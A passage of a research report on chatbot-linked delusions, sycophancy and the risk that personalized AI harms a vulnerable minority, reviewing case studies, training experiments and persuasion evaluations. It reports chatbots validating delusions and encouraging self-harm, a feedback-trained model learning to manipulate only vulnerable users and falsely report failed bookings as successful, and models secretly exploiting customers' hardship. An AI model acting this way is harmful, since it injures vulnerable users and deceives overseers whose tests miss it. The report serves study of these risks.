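The shares differ in what was counted, as well as in the unit. OpenAI counted signs of illness, whatever the cause. Anthropic's researchers counted conversations that might distort a belief, including conversations with people who had no illness. Only the Vanderbilt figure is meant to count people whom a chatbot made worse, and it relies on doctors' notes, which describe the chatbot's effect only as the doctor or patient saw it.

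Converting any of these figures into another requires knowing how often affected people use chatbots and how often their illness shows in what they write. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 has a delusion, writes as many messages as other users, and mentions the delusion in a tenth of them. Then 0.1% of users have a delusion, but 0.01% of messages mention one. If that user wrote ten times as many messages as each of the others, the share of messages would rise to about 0.1%, although the number of people ill would be the same.

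### People who say a chatbot harmed them

More detailed evidence comes from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the rest.

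Clinicians who read the reports found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones (58 reports against 35), which Morrin and colleagues suggest might reflect sycophancy. The consequences included job loss in 17% of all reports, and four relatives or friends described a death by suicide. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about whether a delusion was present, partly because the accounts were short.

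Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 8% mentioned earlier psychosis. Only 9% of reports from relatives and friends mention an earlier diagnosis, but their form did not ask about one. The overall figure of 32% is therefore weak evidence that most of these people had been healthy.

In most of the reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory of past chats. The timing is consistent with chatbot behavior contributing to the harm, but the support group only began collecting reports in August 2025, so they would lean toward recent events regardless. Growth in chatbot use could also help explain the timing.

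Morrin and colleagues say their data can't show how common such harms are or whether chatbots caused them. Reports to a support group for people harmed by chatbots leave out users who think their chatbot was harmless.

### Inside the conversations

Moore and colleagues obtained complete chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the same support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The researchers had a language model label each message using 28 categories and checked a sample of its labels by hand.

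Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of its messages showed some form of sycophancy, but the researchers' definition includes summarizing what the user has just said, as good tutors also do. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

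The study has no logs from ordinary users for comparison, so it isn't clear how unusual these rates are. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the 19 cases can show what happens in a delusional conversation but not how often flattering conversations become delusional.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk longer anyway may have been more likely to become romantic.

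### Who leads whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same set of messages, from the logs of 19 people, to examine whether the chatbot was leading users or following them. They described a rival view that the chatbot only followed, and that the users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever it said.

In a statistical test, the chatbot's past messages helped to predict whether a user's next message would be delusional, beyond what the user's own past messages predicted, and by far more than chance would explain. Users had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them (5.68 compared with 1.25 on the model's scale), but the effect of a single user message also faded faster.

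Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on users as "longer-lasting" than the users' influence on the chatbot, but both were brief, with half-lives of 0.81 and 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence became the stronger of the two only after about two turns, when it had lost more than 80% of its initial strength. Each side's influence on itself lasted longer, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest of all. This suggests that once a chatbot has joined in a delusion, its own earlier messages make it more likely to continue.

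Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove causation. Labeling errors alone could make the chatbot appear to lead, because the automatic labels missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. For example, a user might hint at a delusion, the labeling might miss the hint, and the chatbot might spell it out. If the user then writes a clearly delusional message, the chatbot will seem to have introduced the idea. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could also make a user's messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot could simply be following the user.

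### A case in detail

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) reports that her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier and that she had worked on large language models herself. The chatbot warned her about its limits, but it also told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something."

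Doctors hospitalized her and treated her with antipsychotics, and the delusion went away. Three months later it returned, and she needed another short hospital stay.

This is unusually good evidence about a single patient, because her doctors could read the chat logs as well as examine her. It still doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because before the first episode she had slept very little and was taking a prescription stimulant, and both can contribute to psychosis. Dolan (2025), in *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, also treats sleep loss and medication as competing explanations. The relapse doesn't separate these possible causes, since by then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily.

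### Causing, worsening or featuring in a delusion

There are three ways to read a case like this. The chatbot may have caused a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It may have worsened an illness that had already begun or was about to begin. Or it may merely feature in a delusion that would have been just as severe without the chatbot.

In some cases, AI is clearly only the subject matter of the delusion. The best examples are the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of chatbot use. Patients have long built new technology into their delusions. A classic 1919 psychiatric paper described people who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later appeared in delusions too.

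In other cases, the illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have started his illness, but it may have made the illness harder to treat.

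The best argument that chatbots worsen some cases is that they can interfere with recovery. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. If a patient refuses treatment because a chatbot told him he is well, the chatbot has harmed him even though it played no part in starting his illness.

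Heavy use is much weaker evidence because it can be a symptom. People who are already manic often sleep little and talk a lot, so they may send a chatbot hundreds of messages a night. People who feel that something strange is happening may turn to a chatbot because their families don't believe them. In both cases, use and symptoms would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect. López González describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem that psychiatrists hope to study with chat logs.

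Dated logs could show whether delusional ideas appeared before heavy use began, which would rule out some explanations, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. The evidence so far makes it likely that chatbots have worsened some people's illnesses, mainly because validation, isolation and bad medical advice could all plausibly do this and all appear in the records. It is much less clear that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and no study has reliably estimated how often either happens.

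### Is reinforcement a kind of persuasion?

Reinforcing a user's existing belief counts as persuasion, as the experiments measure it, if the belief ends up stronger than it would otherwise have been.

A chatbot can affect a belief without strengthening it. Suppose a man is 60% sure that his neighbors are spying on him, and that his sister would have talked him down to 20% within a month. If a chatbot's nightly agreement keeps him at 60%, its effect is 40 points, although surveys at the start and end of the month would show no change. Suppose instead that his illness would have taken him to 95% whatever he read. A chatbot that agreed with him as he went from 60% to 95% had no effect, even though its messages seem to have persuaded him.

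Most persuasion experiments would miss this kind of effect because the researchers choose which side the chatbot argues, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side. Suppose half of its users rate a policy at 30 and half at 70, and its agreement pushes everyone 5 points further from the middle. The average stays at 50, so a trial that compared only the average with a control group's would show no effect. To detect it, researchers would also have to compare the standard deviation, which would rise from 20 points to 25, or look separately at people who started on each side.

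In the experiment closest to reinforcement, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It persuaded ordinary participants, so chatbots can strengthen beliefs that aren't symptoms of illness. But being unsure about a conspiracy theory is very different from having a delusion, which psychiatry defines as a belief that hardly changes in response to contrary evidence. Someone with a delusion may accept every message that confirms it and reject all others, so "susceptible" misdescribes some of these users.

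Users also receive different messages. A sycophantic chatbot may tell one person that her soup recipe is brilliant and another that he is a prophet. If only the second person comes to harm, he may be more susceptible to flattery, or he may just have given the chatbot a more dangerous idea to agree with. The records can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show how she would have responded if the chatbot had kept telling her she was a prophet.

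## What each pattern implies for the risk from personalized AI

A rough estimate of the total harm from chatbots depends on how far each person's beliefs move and how much damage a move of that size does. It doesn't require knowing why some users are harmed and others aren't.

### When the average matters and when the tail does

Write Δ(*i*) for the change that a chatbot causes in person *i*'s belief, and h(Δ) for the harm that follows from a change of that size. Then

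expected harm = sum over *i* of the expected value of h(Δ(*i*))

If harm grows in proportion to the change, so that h(Δ) = *k*Δ, the total harm is *k* × number of people × average change, however the changes are distributed. If harm begins only at some threshold, the total is the number of people past the threshold times the harm each of them suffers, and the average change is a poor guide to it.

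Votes are close to the proportional case. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, all of whom vote in a race between two candidates, and it raises each user's chance of voting for the first candidate by 1 percentage point. (Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about that effect on a yes/no question about basic income.) The first candidate gains about a million votes and the second loses about a million. The result would be the same if the chatbot completely won over one user in a hundred and had no effect on the rest. The harm to the country isn't proportional to the number of votes changed, because a candidate takes office only by finishing ahead, but it still depends only on that number.

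Psychosis is closer to the threshold case. Suppose severe harm requires a move of 50 points on a 100-point belief scale, and 1 user in 10,000 moves that far while nobody else moves. Among 100 million users, 10,000 are severely harmed, but the average change is only 0.005 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial comparing averages would need about 390 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change, far more than the number who use the chatbot.

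The table compares this case with one in which all 100 million users move by one point. The first three rows are in arbitrary units.

| How harm depends on the change | Everyone moves 1 point | 1 in 10,000 moves 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the change | 100 million | 0.5 million |
| Proportional to its square | 100 million | 25 million |
| Proportional to its cube | 100 million | 1,250 million |
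| Only moves of 50 points or more do harm | 0 people | 10,000 people |

With these numbers, the tail dominates only if harm grows faster than about the 2.35th power of the change, so it isn't enough for large changes to be disproportionately harmful. In the second row, the average harm is the square of the average change plus the variance of the changes, and an ordinary randomized trial can't measure that variance.

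A vote lost in one household also offsets a vote gained in another, but helping one person doesn't undo a severe harm to someone else. A chatbot that talks one person out of a delusion and another into one has still harmed the second.

Financial harm lies in between. A chatbot could cause $500 million in losses by costing 100 million users $5 each or by costing 10,000 users $50,000 each. Few people would notice losing $5, but many of the 10,000 would lose all their savings.

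Small, uniform effects can also severely harm a few people if many are already close to a threshold. For example, people might stop taking a necessary medicine once their distrust of doctors is 2 SD above the average. If distrust follows a bell curve, about 2.28% of people are past that point. A chatbot that raises everyone's distrust by 0.05 SD increases the share to 2.56%, which adds roughly 280,000 people among 100 million users. These people are harmed because they were already close to the threshold, even though they are no easier to persuade than anyone else.

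### Can a chatbot find vulnerable users by itself?

These calculations treat the size of each person's change as given. A chatbot that learned whom to press hardest could make the tail heavier, even if its developers never intended it to choose among recipients. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval could produce such a chatbot. In their main test, the simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. The training worked as follows:

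1. One language model wrote thousands of users' opening messages, each with a short profile.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had ordinary safety training, replied.
3. Another copy of the same model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first and fewer like the second.
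5. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

When every user gave high ratings to replies that indulged them, the chatbot began to encourage harmful behavior within a few cycles. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for them. The chatbot called the plan "clever" and told her to keep an eye on the inventory.

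The researchers then made only 2% of users reward such replies. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied independence. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Made-up ratings show why approval alone can lead to this.

| Reply | Rating by vulnerable users (2%) | Rating by other users (98%) |
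|---|---|---|
| Encourages gambling | 9 | 3 |
| Discourages gambling | 4 | 8 |

A chatbot that discourages everyone gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone gets 3.12. One that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 8.02. That is only 0.1 points better than discouraging everyone, but training that rewards higher ratings will favor encouraging only the vulnerable users if the chatbot can identify them.

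That condition is hard to meet when few users are vulnerable. With these ratings, the chatbot gets a higher expected rating by encouraging a particular user only if it is more than 50% sure that the user is vulnerable. Since only 2% are, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to make the chatbot that sure. A profile that all but labels someone gullible is strong enough evidence, but most ordinary messages aren't.

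Williams and colleagues also tested subtler clues to who was vulnerable, though in a population where half the users were. In one version, vulnerable and other users sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. At those rates, among 1,000 users of whom 20 were vulnerable, it would behave harmfully toward 15 vulnerable users and 196 others. Disapproval from the 196 would outweigh approval from the 15, so training would probably not produce that behavior. An assistant that remembers months of conversation may have much stronger clues.

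The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability itself. In another version, the only visible difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the people who liked red.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in a ticket-booking task, where the chatbot had learned to falsely claim that failed bookings had succeeded, this filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

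### What simulated users leave open

The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from training on approval, but not how often it would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. Anthropic's data make such a minority plausible, since Claude users approved more often of conversations with potential for harm. However, the simulation supplied a rating for every conversation, while real users rarely leave one, so random variation in the ratings could easily hide a rare group's preferences.

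The simulation also identified people who approve of harmful replies, but they may not be the people those replies change most. Someone determined to gamble might like an encouraging chatbot but gamble just as much without it. Another user might dislike being contradicted but change their mind anyway.

Later work with real users confirms that chatbots can learn to exploit approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot partly on the "love" reactions that people gave its messages. When the researchers put heavy weight on these reactions, the chatbot began to say goodbye repeatedly, because phrases like "bye, sending love!" had often received them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0%, but the chatbot did not say goodbye repeatedly.

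*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with a chatbot in public use. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict approval favored flattery. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on those predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies. In both cases, though, the distortion appeared in replies to users in general. Developers can notice a chatbot that says goodbye too often much more easily than one that misbehaves with 2% of people.

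A test of newer models came closer to targeting, but involved no training on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Every customer message came in two versions, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

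For each version, the researchers measured how much the secret goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option. They measured targeting as the difference between the two increases. In one example, an airline customer short of money could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the secret goal, but with the goal it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

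Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to promote, and 12 exploited emotional distress or money trouble more than the opposite situation. Across the nine open-source models, the targeting effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For the newest Gemini model in the test, the effects were 19.4 and 21.6 points, respectively. Having nobody to talk to made no difference in the open-source models, and they exploited a lack of knowledge slightly less than its opposite.

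Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the secret goal, and GPT-5.4-mini was more likely to exploit a customer's wealth than their poverty. Greater capability therefore does not inevitably lead to targeting.

The instructions specified which option to promote but didn't mention the customer's weakness, so the models used it without being told to. The customers were synthetic, though, and each stated their situation outright. The study shows that many models will use a vulnerability a customer mentions, but not that they look for vulnerable people or succeed in persuading them.

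Removing users' approval from training might not prevent sycophancy either. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyze a company that wants its model to seem as reliable as advertised to users who can't tell how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shading some answers toward what users already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating answers away from their beliefs.

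### Could even a rational user come to believe something false?

If only some users are vulnerable, a company might prevent most harm by identifying and protecting them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe a model in which this wouldn't work, because every user is the same. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The model makes these assumptions:

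- A claim, such as "vaccines are dangerous", is false, but the user starts out 50% sure of it.
- In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
- With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
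- She assumes that it always does the latter.

Each chatbot message multiplies the user's odds on the view it supports by 1.5, which is 60% divided by 40%. If she states the false view three times and the chatbot agrees each time, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%. She now states it more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to support it. She becomes 99% sure once the messages for the false view outnumber those against it by 12.

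The chance that an impartial chatbot ever produces such a run is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. As π rises, more users end up 99% sure of the falsehood, and half of them do when the chatbot is always sycophantic. In one set of simulations at π = 0.8, some users became convinced of the truth and others of the falsehood, although they all started with the same belief.

In this model, the differences between users come entirely from chance, so no questionnaire given beforehand could have identified who would be misled.

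Chandra and colleagues tested two safeguards. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the number of confident false beliefs but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and letting them estimate how often reduced the number much further, although users still did worse with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. A very sycophantic chatbot was less dangerous to informed users because they could recognize it more easily. Some risk remained even with both safeguards in place.

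The high rates depend mainly on users' mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial. An informed user in the model knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not its value of π. If the true values of π are spread as informed users expect, a standard result in probability theory implies that on average at most 1 in 99 of them will ever become 99% sure of a falsehood they initially thought 50% likely. That could still be a million of 100 million users, but it is far less than half. Real users may fall somewhere between informed users and those who believe the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose delusions continued even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

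The starting belief matters too. A user who gives a false idea only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true needs 29 more messages for it than against it, instead of 12. She would also rarely state it, so the chatbot would mostly support her true belief. Few people think it at all likely that they are a prophet, but someone in the early stages of psychosis might. Vulnerability then differs between people because of what they already believe rather than how they reason. The model therefore better explains how ordinary people become sure of something plausible but false, such as a bad investment idea, than how they become psychotic.

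*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot that produces examples that would be likely if the user's guess were correct, and a user who mistakes them for fair samples of the world. The paper proves that individuals become more and more certain while the average belief across many such users doesn't change. If 100 people each start out 30% sure of something, about 30 of them will eventually be almost certain it is true and about 70 almost certain it is false. The average remains 30%, so comparing averages would miss the change.

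Batista and Griffiths tested part of this with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over the next two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants more examples, and they revised their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| Examples given by the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
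|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. This supports the view that an ordinary chatbot can keep a user from noticing a mistake without saying anything false. It is weaker evidence for runaway conviction, since confidence rose by only about 5 points on average, in a game with nothing at stake. The comparison with random numbers is somewhat uncertain because 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

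### What safety tests measure

Companies' tests of persuasion mostly measure effects on groups. One of the largest, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read one-sided cards on the same subject. The researchers secretly instructed the model to argue for one side and, in some conversations, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear.

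The researchers then compared the odds that people in each group would strengthen their original belief, switch sides, or commit some of their bonus payment. If a chatbot hardens opinions on both sides, this comparison will show that beliefs strengthened, whereas the opposing shifts could cancel out in a single average. But the result records only whether each person's belief grew stronger or changed sides, not how far it moved, so a few extreme changes would count the same as an equal number of slight ones.

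The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when told to use them and 8.8% when not, but the instruction often made no significant difference to how many people it persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A tactic that puts off most people might still work on a few, and these results wouldn't show it. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable people might be exploited to future research. They also note that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, which limits any test with human participants.

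Testing a chatbot's behavior toward simulated vulnerable people avoids that problem, but a general test can miss targeted behavior. Williams and colleagues found that the model that had learned to exploit 2% of users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. They recommend examining conversations like those used in training. Testers could also use matched messages that differ in one trait at a time, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, but this would help only if they tried the right trait, and they would be unlikely to think of one like favorite color.

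Monitoring real conversations has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with about 83% accuracy, but the detectors did noticeably worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area. One reason OpenAI gave was that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it prepares for severe risks from its models, the company tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had disappeared from the framework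 entirely. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

A ban on political manipulation targets people who misuse the product and addresses harm that depends on the average persuasive effect. It does not address a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion without anyone intending it. An average persuasion score would have missed that harm too, so dropping the persuasion category probably matters more for elections than for delusions. OpenAI separately measures how ChatGPT answers users in a mental health crisis.

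European rules could lead OpenAI to test for persuasion again. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how its practices align with new legal requirements, including the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). According to Akbulut and colleagues, that code covers harmful manipulation. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but because of a model's hacking abilities.

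### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. The first covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. The second covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

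The first ban covers significant harm to a group as well as to an individual, so it could apply to a deceptive campaign that affects many people. It wouldn't apply to a chatbot that shifted votes by 1 point with accurate arguments, however important the election. The second ban mentions only harm to a person, so it better fits severe harm to a few people.

Both bans cover a system whose effect is to distort behavior, even if that isn't its objective. A company might break the second ban if its chatbot learned from feedback to target vulnerable users, even if nobody had planned it. The list of vulnerabilities clearly covers poverty, but it is less clear whether it covers a healthy person who hasn't slept for a week or someone with undiagnosed psychosis. In the airline example, the customer's money trouble would probably count as a vulnerability, but a loss of $270 might not count as significant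 harm.
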